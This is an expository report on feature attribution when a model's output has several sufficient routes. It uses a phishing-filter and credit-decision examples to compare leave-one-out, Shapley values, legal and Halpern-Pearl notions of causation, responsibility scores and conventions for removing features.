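# Attributing a model's output to input features when several sufficient routes to the output exist

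## Why removing one feature at a time can miss every cause

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. The model might be a credit scorer, an image classifier or a language model, and the parts might be columns of a table, patches of an image, words, or whole documents in a prompt. Engineers use these scores to debug a model, and auditors use them to check whether it relies on something it should ignore. Many attribution methods are based on removing a part of the input and observing how the output changes.

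Removing one feature at a time can miss every cause when an input contains more than enough to produce its output. If either of two sentences in a prompt would alone have led a language model to the same answer, removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. Attribution methods give incompatible results here. Some give both sentences zero, some divide the credit between them, and some name only one.

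*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 removal-based methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to analyse (such as the predicted probability or the prediction error), and how to summarize the effects of many removals in a readable form. A *feature* is any part of the input that one can keep or remove as a unit. *Removal* means deleting the feature or replacing it with something meant to carry no information, such as a blank or a typical value. Most models need all their features to produce an output, so an analyst needs a convention for removing one.

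Once the analyst has fixed a convention for removing features, a function v(S) can be defined that gives the model's output when only the features in the set S remain. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) requires that such a function, when it extends an existing model, not depend on the values of features outside S and agree with the original model when S contains every feature. Everything that can be learned about an output by removing features is contained in v, and removal-based methods differ in how many of its values they use.

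### A phishing filter with two routes to the same flag

Take an email filter with a fixed rule. It flags any message that has a malicious link (A), and it also flags any message that has both an urgent demand (B) and a password request (C). It ignores the greeting (D). In symbols, flag = A or (B and C). The message to explain has all four features, and the filter flags it. Removal is easy here, since the filter responds only to the presence of each feature and one can delete any of them from the message. With 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, v takes these values:

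| Features kept (S) | v(S) | Why |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no ground for a flag |
| A | 1 | link |
| B | 0 | demand without a password request |
| C | 0 | password request without a demand |
| A, B | 1 | link |
| A, C | 1 | link |
| B, C | 1 | demand and password request together |
| A, B, C | 1 | both grounds |

Adding D to any row doesn't change the value, so the eight rows cover all sixteen subsets of the four features. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, call a feature like D a null feature. Its absence makes no difference in any combination with the others, so a good attribution gives it no credit.

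The simplest way to score features using v is to remove each one in turn while keeping all the others. If N is the full set of features, the *leave-one-out score* of feature i is v(N) − v(N without i). The occlusion method for images works this way. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes it as moving a square patch across the image and giving each pixel the average change in the output while the patch covers it. For tabular data, one can replace a column's value with its average over the dataset. Leave-one-out scoring needs only n further runs of the model for n features.

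If we remove the link (A) from the phishing message, the demand and the password request still produce a flag, so A scores 1 − 1 = 0. If we remove either the demand (B) or the password request (C), the link still produces the flag, so B and C also score 0. The greeting (D), which the filter ignores, scores 0 too, so the scores don't distinguish it from the three features the filter uses.

No other calculation on the same measurements could fix this. Leave-one-out uses five of the sixteen values of v, one for the whole message and four for the message with a single feature removed, and all five are 1. A filter that flagged every email would give the same five values. The two filters differ only when more than one feature is removed. Removing A and B together, or A and C together, stops the original filter from flagging the message.

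We can describe what the scores miss using sets of features. A *sufficient set* is a set of features that keeps the output unchanged even when we remove or vary all the others. The set {A, B} is sufficient for the flag, but only because it contains A. A *minimal sufficient set* is one that stops being sufficient if we remove any member. The message has two of these, {A} and {B, C}, and each is one route to the flag. An output is *overdetermined* when the input contains more than one minimal sufficient set.

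Overdetermination depends on the input as well as the model. Suppose the sender had left out the link. The message would still have B, C and D, and the same filter would still flag it. Leave-one-out would then correctly give the demand and the password request scores of 1 and the greeting a score of 0. An analyst could therefore test leave-one-out on messages with one route each, find it reliable, and then get four zeros on a more blatant phishing message that has more than one route.

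### How long people have known, and how bad it gets

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the failure with the Boolean expression "1 OR 1", which equals one. If the first value is masked, the result is still one, so the first value looks irrelevant. By symmetry, the second does too. They were criticizing two general explanation methods from 2008, which scored a feature by comparing the prediction with its average over other values of that feature. Averaging fails here just as masking does, because "0 OR 1" and "1 OR 1" both equal one and so does their average. They proposed observing every subset of the features instead. This leads to the Shapley value, which is a feature's marginal effect averaged over all orders in which the features could be added, but the number of subsets doubles with each new feature.

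Most real outputs vary on a scale, so removing one feature at a time (leave-one-out) can miss part of a feature's contribution rather than all of it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies credit among cooperating language-model agents, for which leave-one-out is one of the most common heuristics. In one case with redundant work, a reference attribution gave three roles 3.0, 11.0 and 0.0, while leave-one-out gave them 0.0, 8.0 and 0.0. Leave-one-out therefore scored the first role the same as the third, which had contributed nothing. This single case was chosen to illustrate the point and doesn't show how often such losses occur.

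*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares single-pixel occlusion with Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, on image classifiers. After about 20 removals, deleting the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients changed the output more than deleting those ranked highest by occlusion. The paper's tentative explanation is that no single white pixel in the centre of the image has a prominent role, but deleting several together lowers the output. Covert and colleagues likewise warn that removing features individually can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a good deal as a group.

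The zeros are defensible because each correctly shows that removing that one feature, with everything else unchanged, would not have let the message through. A sender trying to get past the filter can learn from A's score that deleting the link will not be enough. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which applies the same formula to investment returns, treats two zeros in a redundant case as an under-allocation, but that is a flaw only if the scores are meant to divide up the whole result. Khakzar and colleagues write more cautiously that equal scores "could be" the desirable outcome for repeated features that each suffice alone. The mistake is to conclude from a zero that the feature played no part, which is easy to do when the zeros are listed without explanation.

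### Two stones and one bottle

The leave-one-out score is a numerical version of an old test for causes, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the test to David Hume, who wrote of cause and effect in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis made it precise in 1973 by saying that an actual event e causally depends on another actual event c if e would not have occurred without c.

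In a stock example, a girl called Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. The bottle would not have shattered if she had not thrown the rock, and according to Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, this seems to be just what makes her throw a cause. Suppose Billy throws a second rock at the same moment, also hard enough to break the bottle. The bottle would still break if either throw alone were removed. Removing one throw at a time therefore identifies neither as a cause, even though the two rocks broke the bottle.

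This story is easily confused with another version, in which Suzy's stone arrives first and Billy's would have shattered the bottle otherwise (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025, *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*). This is preemption. Suzy's throw is plainly the cause, but the test misses it. Lewis could deal with some cases of preemption by looking for a chain of dependence. When one assassin fires and the other holds back on seeing it, the death depends on the bullet in flight, and that bullet depends on the assassin who fired. When two stones hit simultaneously, there is no such chain, because the shattering depends on neither stone in flight. Lewis set these symmetrical cases aside because, he said, people have no clear judgement about them. According to Hitchcock (2007), many other authors did take them as counterexamples to the test, and none of the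 attempts to deal with preemption and overdetermination was entirely satisfactory. Sarmiento and colleagues still described disagreement in 2025.

The table of v doesn't show whether the phishing message resembles the simultaneous stones or the stone that arrives first. One programmer might write the filter to look for a link and stop once it finds one, so that the demand and the password request never enter the computation. Another might have it evaluate both conditions and then combine them. The two programs share every value of v, so anyone who works from inputs and outputs alone has to give the two routes the same status. Unlike in the bottle example, one of the filter's routes needs two features, which will matter when dividing the credit.

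### The same gap inside the model

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has inherited the counterfactual test's failure to detect causes that are each sufficient on their own. To find which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, researchers usually ablate a component by overwriting its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. They keep the components whose ablation changes the output by more than some threshold. In Mueller's example, two neurons each raise a third close to its ceiling. When both are active, ablating either one barely changes the third neuron's activation, so researchers discard both. The argument applies to any method that intervenes on one of many simultaneous causes, whether they are internal components or inputs. Mueller adds that if networks encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly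 than others, single ablations will miss those kinds disproportionately.

A large network has too many combinations of components to test them all. One of Mueller's suggestions is to intervene in both directions, ablating a component where it is active and injecting its activation where it is not. For the phishing filter, injection means adding one feature to an empty message. This identifies the link as a cause, since v({A}) − v(none) = 1. The demand and the password request still each score 0, because they have no effect unless they occur together. Testing one feature at a time therefore misses this second route even when done in both directions, so some search over sets of features seems unavoidable.

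It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components which push the output the same way often have additive effects, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Two later papers offer suggestive evidence. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating single units barely changed a language model's next-word predictions, while ablating a block of them had a larger effect than the sum of the individual effects. It interprets this as "redundancy, not irrelevance". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons in three small language models, overwriting their activations to push the model towards a wrong answer. Where overwriting the whole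 group succeeded, two subsets with no neurons in common each succeeded alone on 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This shows that there can be several ways to change an answer, but it does not establish that the original answer had several sufficient sets of causes.

### The order of work

The first step in explaining the flag on the phishing message is to decide what the explanation is for. There are two answers to which features would have been enough, but no feature was indispensable. The second step is to choose a convention for removing features, which is trivial for this filter but contentious for most real models. The third is to search for the sufficient sets, because the table of v is too large to write out for an input with hundreds of features. The fourth is to compute scores from combined removals, gradients or the list of sufficient sets,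 and the last is to check the result against the model. Two applications to language models are harder: prompts that repeat the same evidence, and the reasons a model gives for its own output. Both affect how much an attribution can establish when several routes exist.

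## Choosing the question: necessary, sufficient or contributing

People who ask why the filter flagged the message may want different things. The sender wants to know what to take out so that the next message gets through. A manager reviewing the flag wants evidence that was enough to justify it. An engineer may want a list of everything in the message that the rule could have acted on. If a message has only one route to the flag, the same list answers all three. This message has two routes, so the lists differ, and an analyst who doesn't choose a question first will report whichever list the software computes.

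Each list can be defined using only the minimal sufficient sets. A feature is *necessary* if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, because removing it breaks every route. It is *sufficient alone* if it forms a minimal sufficient set by itself. It is *contributing* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The table applies these definitions to the phishing message and to the same message without its link.

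| | Message with all four features | Same message without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A} and {B, C} | {B, C} |
| Necessary | none | B, C |
| Sufficient alone | A | none |
| Contributing | A, B, C | B, C |

In the message without the link, the necessary features and the contributing features are the same, because there is only one minimal sufficient set. When there are two minimal sufficient sets, each contains a feature that the other lacks, and that feature contributes without being necessary. The greeting (D) is not necessary, sufficient or contributing in either message.

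An output with several sufficient routes can still have a necessary feature. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explaining classifiers, gives an input with four features whose minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Feature 1 is in both, so it is necessary. Leave-one-out would give feature 1 a nonzero score and the other three zero. These scores may mislead an analyst more than zeros for all four would, because feature 1 appears to account for the whole output.

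### Reasons for an output and ways to change it

Researchers who use logic to prove explanations correct work with two kinds of feature set. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can be changed to produce a different output while the other features stay fixed. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) matches abductive explanations to the question of why the model chose this class, and contrastive explanations to why it did not choose another.

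In the phishing example, the abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {B, C}. The contrastive explanations, or *contrastive sets*, are {A, B} and {A, C}, the two pairs whose joint removal lets the message through. The condition "whatever values the other features take" is easy to satisfy here because each feature is either present or absent and adding one never cancels a flag. A set that triggers the flag on its own therefore still triggers it when other features are present. The condition is harder to satisfy in models with numerical inputs, which is one reason the choice of removal convention matters.

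Each kind of set determines the other. A contrastive set is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every minimal sufficient set, and a minimal sufficient set is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every contrastive set. If a sender changes some features but leaves one sufficient set untouched, that set still guarantees the flag. If the changes reach every sufficient set, the untouched features can't guarantee the flag, so some change to the other features will remove it. In the example, the sender has to remove A and either B or C to break both routes, so the contrastive sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. The minimal sets that share a member with both are {A} and {B, C}, which are the original routes. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, traces this duality to earlier work by Reiter, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023)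 notes that algorithms rely on it to list all the sets.

The duality implies that a feature contributes exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set, so an analyst who knows all the minimal ways to change an output also knows every feature that contributed to it. It also implies that a feature is necessary exactly when it is a contrastive set by itself, and that an output is overdetermined exactly when some contrastive set has more than one member.

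The terms in this literature can mislead. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) mentions "necessary reasons" as another name for contrastive explanations. By that usage {A, B} is a necessary reason for the flag, although neither A nor B is necessary. The pair isn't necessary either, because a sender could also avoid the flag by changing A and C. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) uses "relevant" for what this report calls contributing. Readers therefore have to check which sets a paper uses to define "necessary" or "relevant".

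### Which features were causes

Legal scholars developed much the same idea in response to the failure of the "but for" test. Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", builds on Hart and Honoré's 1959 work. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. The demand passes because {B, C} is sufficient and {C} alone is not. The link passes because {A} is sufficient and the empty set is not. The greeting fails because any sufficient set that contains it is still sufficient without it.

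Judged only by the filter's inputs and output, a feature passes the NESS test exactly when it contributes. Each member of a minimal sufficient set passes, because the set is no longer sufficient without it. Conversely, if a set stops being sufficient when it loses B, then every minimal sufficient set inside it contains B. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, reports that Wright calls this kind of necessity *weak*, because it holds even when other sets are also sufficient. Wright's *strong* necessity is "but for" dependence, which no feature of the phishing message has.

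Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define *actual causation*, the causing of one particular event, by testing whether the outcome would depend on a factor if certain other things were held at chosen values. The flag doesn't depend on the demand as things stand, but it would if the link were absent. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. The first two allow the analyst, within limits, to set other factors to values they did not have, so the link, the demand and the password request each count as a cause of the flag. The 2015 version only allows the analyst to hold other factors at their actual values, and no single feature passes that test. The causes are instead the pairs {A, B} and {A, C}, and each of the three features is only *part* of a cause. Since the filter's features don't influence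 one another, the causes under the 2015 version are the contrastive sets.

Halpern's example is a forest fire, with a lightning strike and a dropped match. He grants that it is arguably an advantage to call each of them a cause when either would have been enough. But under the older versions of his definition, each is also a cause when the fire needs both, so only the 2015 version distinguishes the two cases. Unless the writer states which version applies, a reader told that "A is a cause of the output" can't tell whether removing A would have changed the output.

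The oldest version of the definition, from 2001, also counts some features as causes when they don't contribute. In a message with a link and an urgent demand but no password request, the only minimal sufficient set is {A}, the link, so the demand doesn't contribute. The 2001 definition still makes the demand a cause, because the flag would depend on it if the link were absent and the password request present. Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample of the same form in 2003, about a prisoner and two guns, and Halpern and Pearl changed the definition in response.

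When features come in amounts, whether one counts as a cause can also depend on which alternative values the analyst considers possible for another. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms would have killed them, each company's share was sufficient but not necessary. If it took 80 kilograms, the larger share was both necessary and sufficient, and the smaller one seems not to be a cause. Under the two older definitions, though, the second company is still a cause if the first could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, because the second company's 60 could then have been needed to kill the fish. An analyst explaining a credit decision faces the same problem with income and debt.

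### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a factor is a cause doesn't show how close it came to being decisive. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. A factor that is not a cause has responsibility 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1.

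For the phishing message, one change is enough to make any contributing feature decisive. Removing the demand or the password request makes the link decisive, and removing the link makes the demand and the password request each decisive. A, B and C therefore get 1/2 each, and D gets 0. In this filter, the formula equals one divided by the size of the smallest contrastive set that contains the feature.

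Equal scores may seem wrong, because the link is enough by itself and the demand also needs the password request. The definition ignores that difference because it counts only the fewest changes needed to make a factor decisive. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) admits that the definition is naive and discusses alternatives, such as counting how many different changes make a factor decisive. The link would then score higher, because it becomes decisive if we remove the demand, the password request or both, while the demand becomes decisive only if we remove the link and keep the password request. Halpern also cites psychological experiments in which people's judgements of responsibility seemed to reflect both considerations. I would not read the original scores as shares of the output, since here they add up to 1.5.

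### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl gave necessity and sufficiency a probabilistic form, which Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, take as their starting point. Write x for the presence of a feature, x′ for its absence, y for a flag and y′ for no flag. A subscript marks what we impose on the message, so that y with subscript x means that the filter would flag the message if we made the feature present. The two quantities are:

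- Probability of necessity: P(y′ₓ′ | x, y), the chance that a flagged message with the feature would have passed without it.
- Probability of sufficiency: P(yₓ | x′, y′), the chance that an unflagged message without the feature would be flagged if we added it.

For the phishing message, the probability of necessity is 0 for every feature, because removing any one of them leaves the flag in place. To find a feature's probability of sufficiency, we add it to a reference case. If the reference is an empty message, this probability is 1 for the link and 0 for the demand.

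The link's probability of sufficiency would be 1 with any reference, but the demand's would not always be 0. Suppose the reference is a collection of unflagged messages that contain no demand, and 30% of them ask for a password. Adding a demand would trigger the filter for that 30%, so the demand's probability of sufficiency would be 0.3. Because this number depends on the reference, a report that gives it without naming the reference is incomplete.

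With the empty message as the reference, the demand gets the same pair of zeros as the greeting. Watson and colleagues score sets of features instead of single ones, and they use different formulas. Their probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with a given factor that have the output, and their probability of necessity is the share of cases with the output that have the factor. They compare these to the precision and recall of a classifier. If all sixteen combinations of the filter's features are equally likely, the filter flags ten of them, and the formulas give these values:

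| Factor | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| B and C together | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Either A, or B and C together | 1 | 1 |

The greeting's sufficiency of 0.625 equals the overall rate of flags, so its presence is uninformative. The demand's sufficiency is somewhat higher. An explanation that names only the link covers 80% of the flagged combinations, and the other route is needed to cover the rest. These numbers describe the filter's behaviour over a chosen population, so the link's necessity of 0.8 doesn't mean that this particular flag depended on the link, and by Pearl's measure it did not.

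### When one route gets there first

Preemption, as when Suzy's stone arrives before Billy's, can also occur inside a program. Compare a program that follows the instruction "if A return 1, else if B return 1, else return 0" with one that computes "A or B". When A and B are both present, the first program returns 1 without checking B. As with the two versions of the phishing filter, we can't distinguish these programs by their inputs and outputs alone.

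Halpern concludes from such cases that to argue that one factor was the cause and the other only a backup, one needs a variable that would have had a different value if the backup had produced the outcome. In a murder trial with two gunmen, this variable might be the side of the body where the bullet entered. For the first program, it could be a record R of whether the check on B ran and succeeded. When both features are present, R is 0. If we hold R at 0 and remove A, the output changes to 0, so A is a cause under the 2015 definition. Removing B does not change the output, whatever we hold fixed, so B is not a cause. To learn the value of R, an analyst has to read the code or trace its execution.

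The NESS test can give the wrong result if it is stated loosely. In an example of Wright's that Halpern discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death either way, and that the test has no definition of "sufficient" to settle the matter.

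Beckers treats each step of a process as a causal law and requires an unbroken chain of NESS causes from the factor to the result. In the first program, such a chain runs to the output from A but never from B. He also argues that three earlier formalizations were wrong, including Halpern's in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). In one of his test cases, a supervisor will shoot the victim if a trainee assassin does not. The trainee fails to shoot and the supervisor fires. Under Halpern's version, the supervisor's shot is not a cause of the death, though the victim would have lived without it.

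Adding detail about the process can also change what counts as a cause when neither route comes first. In the forest fire, lightning and the match are only parts of a cause under the 2015 definition. Halpern shows that each becomes a cause by itself if we add variables recording whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both. He considers this a merit because someone who includes those variables presumably cares about how the fire started. Two analysts can therefore apply the same definition to the same model and reach different attributions because only one of them included the model's internal steps.

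An analyst who can't inspect the program can still account for uncertainty about how it works. Chockler and Halpern define *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone knows. With both features present, B has responsibility 1/2 if the program computes "A or B" and 0 if it stops after finding A. If the analyst considers the two programs equally likely, B's degree of blame is 1/4.

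### The refused loan

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone whose income is too low or whose credit history is too short, and one applicant fails on both grounds. Each ground is a minimal sufficient set for the refusal. If the lender names only the income, the explanation is true, but the applicant could raise their income and be refused again. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the contrastive set, which here contains both grounds. If the model instead refused only people who failed on both, each ground would be a contrastive set by itself, and fixing either one would be enough.

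Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give a specific statement of the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal, but it does not have to give a contrastive set. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", as quoted in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). In a circular published in the Federal Register, the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), told lenders using artificial intelligence that they could not rely on its sample checklist when the listed reasons did not reflect the real ones. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that circular.

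The CFPB finalized amendments to Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21, but they apparently leave the duty to state reasons unchanged. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs.

A notice can satisfy this duty and still be of little use to the applicant. The official commentary, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant. The word "principal" doesn't settle how to choose between two grounds that were each enough. If the model scored both, neither seems less principal than the other, and the natural course is to state both. A lender whose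 program stops at the first failed check might reply that it "actually considered" only the income. That reply depends on the income check having preempted the other, so the lender would need to support it with the program's code or logs. Even if the reply were legally sound, the applicant would still lack the information needed to succeed next time.

### The forbidden attribute

An auditor checking for discrimination needs to find every feature that was sufficient for a refusal, even if it wasn't necessary. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds that include marital status. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has a low income and anyone who is unmarried, and an auditor examines its refusal of an unmarried applicant with a low income. Changing only the marital status doesn't change the decision, because the low income is enough for a refusal. An auditor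 who stops there will clear a model that has a rule against unmarried people.

The right question is whether marital status contributed to the refusal. It did, because it forms a minimal sufficient set. The auditor can show this by first raising the applicant's income to an acceptable level and then changing the marital status, since the refusal now depends on that forbidden attribute. The older Halpern-Pearl definitions use the same method, supposing that the competing cause is absent. When there are many possible lawful grounds for refusal, the auditor has to neutralize all those that apply before the test is informative.

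A positive result does not show whether the program applied the forbidden rule to a particular applicant. If the program checks income first and stops, it contains the rule but did not apply it to this applicant. That may matter for the applicant's own claim, and the auditor would need an execution trace to establish whether the rule was applied. No attribution method can determine whether the law counts a refusal as discriminatory when a lawful ground would have produced it anyway.

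The 2026 amendments to Regulation B make the distinction more pressing. They removed the provisions supporting disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if it makes no use of a protected attribute. Auditors applying the regulation therefore have more reason to ask whether the model used the attribute itself. If a test that changes one attribute at a time finds no effect, that is poor evidence that the model did not use it.

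## Deciding what it means to remove a feature

Auditors who change only an applicant's marital status may create an applicant who couldn't exist, such as an unmarried person whose file lists a spouse's income. If they change the spouse's income too, the file makes sense again, but they can no longer tell which change affected the model's output. Removing a feature raises the same problem because the analyst has to put something in its place, and that choice can determine how many routes to the output the analysis finds.

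### Two routes in the rule, or two copies in the data

Researchers use "redundancy" to mean two things. The phishing filter's rule is redundant because a link triggers a flag, and so does a demand combined with a password request. A dataset is redundant when two of its columns carry the same signal, such as a distance in both miles and kilometres. A model trained on that dataset may use only the miles column, in which case there is one route to its output, even though either column could be used to predict that output.

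The smallest example has two identical columns, x1 and x2. Both are 1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, so each has mean 0. The model returns x1 and doesn't use x2, and we want to explain its output of 1 for a row where both columns are 1. *Independent removal* replaces a removed column's value with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the values we kept. *Conditional removal* takes replacements only from rows that match the values we kept. In both cases, v is the model's average output over the replacements.

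| Columns kept | v, independent removal | v, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |

The two methods disagree only when we keep x2 and remove x1. Independent removal fills x1 with 1 and −1 equally often, so x1 averages 0. Conditional removal uses only the rows where x2 is 1, and x1 is 1 in all of them.

With two columns, the Shapley value averages over the two orders of adding them. Under independent removal, x1 raises v from 0 to 1 whether we add it first or second, and x2 never changes v, so the scores are 1 and 0. Under conditional removal, whichever column we add first raises v to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each column therefore scores (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and half the credit goes to a column that the model doesn't read. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through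 the same case with columns of 0s and 1s, where the unread column gets x1/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both columns are 1.

Conditional removal also makes the output overdetermined. In the right-hand column of the table, {x1} and {x2} are both minimal sufficient sets, and leave-one-out assigns zero to both features, as it would for a model in which either feature was enough. Under independent removal, the only minimal sufficient set is {x1}.

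The same thing can happen to the phishing filter if urgent demands (B) and password requests (C) always occur together in the mail, while links (A) and greetings occur independently. If we keep only B and fill in the other features from messages that contain B, every result also has C, so the filter flags them all. The minimal sufficient sets are now {A}, {B} and {C} instead of {A} and {B, C}, and the only contrastive set is {A, B, C}. A sender who trusted that result would delete more than necessary, because deleting the link and the demand is enough to get the real message through.

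### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that independent removal is the right choice. They treat the numbers fed into a program as the causes of its output, regardless of any causal relations among the things those numbers describe. To find the effect of one input, we set it by hand and leave the others as they would have been. Setting x2 to 1 this way gives us no information about x1, so we have no reason to fill in x1 from matching rows. Independent removal takes the values of all the removed columns from the same row, so those columns keep their relations to one another.

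Janzing and colleagues criticized the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for estimating Shapley values. The theory used conditional removal, but the software used independent removal as an easier approximation. Other researchers had begun trying to bring the approximation closer to conditional removal, which Janzing and colleagues thought was a mistake.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models, defined a column's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, and found that independent removal came closer to this than conditional removal. But for a linear model, independent removal gives exactly that formula when calculated exactly, so the comparison was almost certain to favor it.

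Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither independent nor conditional removal is right in general. They call independent removal "true to the model" and conditional removal "true to the data", and they give an example of each doing better than the other.

Their example for independent removal is a lender explaining its decisions. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent removal. This test also favours independent removal, because setting a feature to its average while leaving the rest alone is close to what that method simulates. But the test does match the question of a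 refused applicant who wants to know what the lender's model would predict if one of their numbers were different.

The experiment supporting conditional removal used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and ignore the others. Independent removal gives no credit to a causal gene that the Lasso ignored. Conditional removal gives it some, and ranking genes this way recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent removal. This suits a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who doesn't care which of two correlated genes a particular model used.

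Chen and colleagues got much the same benefit as conditional removal by changing the model. When they fitted an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated columns, independent removal also recovered more of the causal genes than it had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional removal took six hours.

The choice between independent and conditional removal also matters to auditors. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on health survey data without body mass index. Conditional removal still gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with columns the model did use, such as waist circumference. They suggest that this could help detect a model that depends on a sensitive attribute through other columns, though they note that ordinary correlation analysis could too. If a lender has left marital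 status out of its model, independent removal will correctly give it zero credit, even if another column acts as a stand-in for it. Conditional removal may give it positive credit, but that isn't evidence that the model contains a rule about marriage.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, in which the removed features respond to the kept ones as they would if someone set the kept ones by hand. In the example of identical columns, x2, which the model doesn't read, then gets credit only if it causes x1, in which case each feature scores 1/2. If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The analyst needs to know how the features cause one another, which is hard with hundreds of columns. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy and calculates both versions on US census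 data.

### Inputs that the model never saw in training

Independent removal can create rows that don't occur in the data. Keeping x2 at 1 and filling x1 with −1 creates one. This is harmless if we know that the model is f = x1, which ignores x2. If we don't know the rule, we are relying on the model's behaviour on an input where its training data didn't constrain it.

A second model returns 3x1 − 2x2. Because the columns are always equal, it gives the same output as f = x1 on every row that exists, and no test on real data can distinguish the two. Conditional removal gives 1/2 and 1/2 for both models. Independent removal gives 3 and −2 for the second, matching the coefficients in its formula. Another training run could produce different weights with identical predictions on real data. An engineer worried about a faulty sensor would still want to know the weights, because if x2 broke and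 read −1 while x1 stayed at 1, the output would jump from 1 to 5.

Strange inputs can distort an image classifier's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the model's prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The paper calls this kind of systematic distortion *missingness bias*.

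The bias can hide real routes or produce false ones. If black patches push a model towards "healthy", a set of patches that shows the whole tumour may not preserve the prediction of "tumour", and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the set isn't sufficient. For a scan that the model calls healthy, almost any set of patches will seem sufficient, possibly even the empty set.

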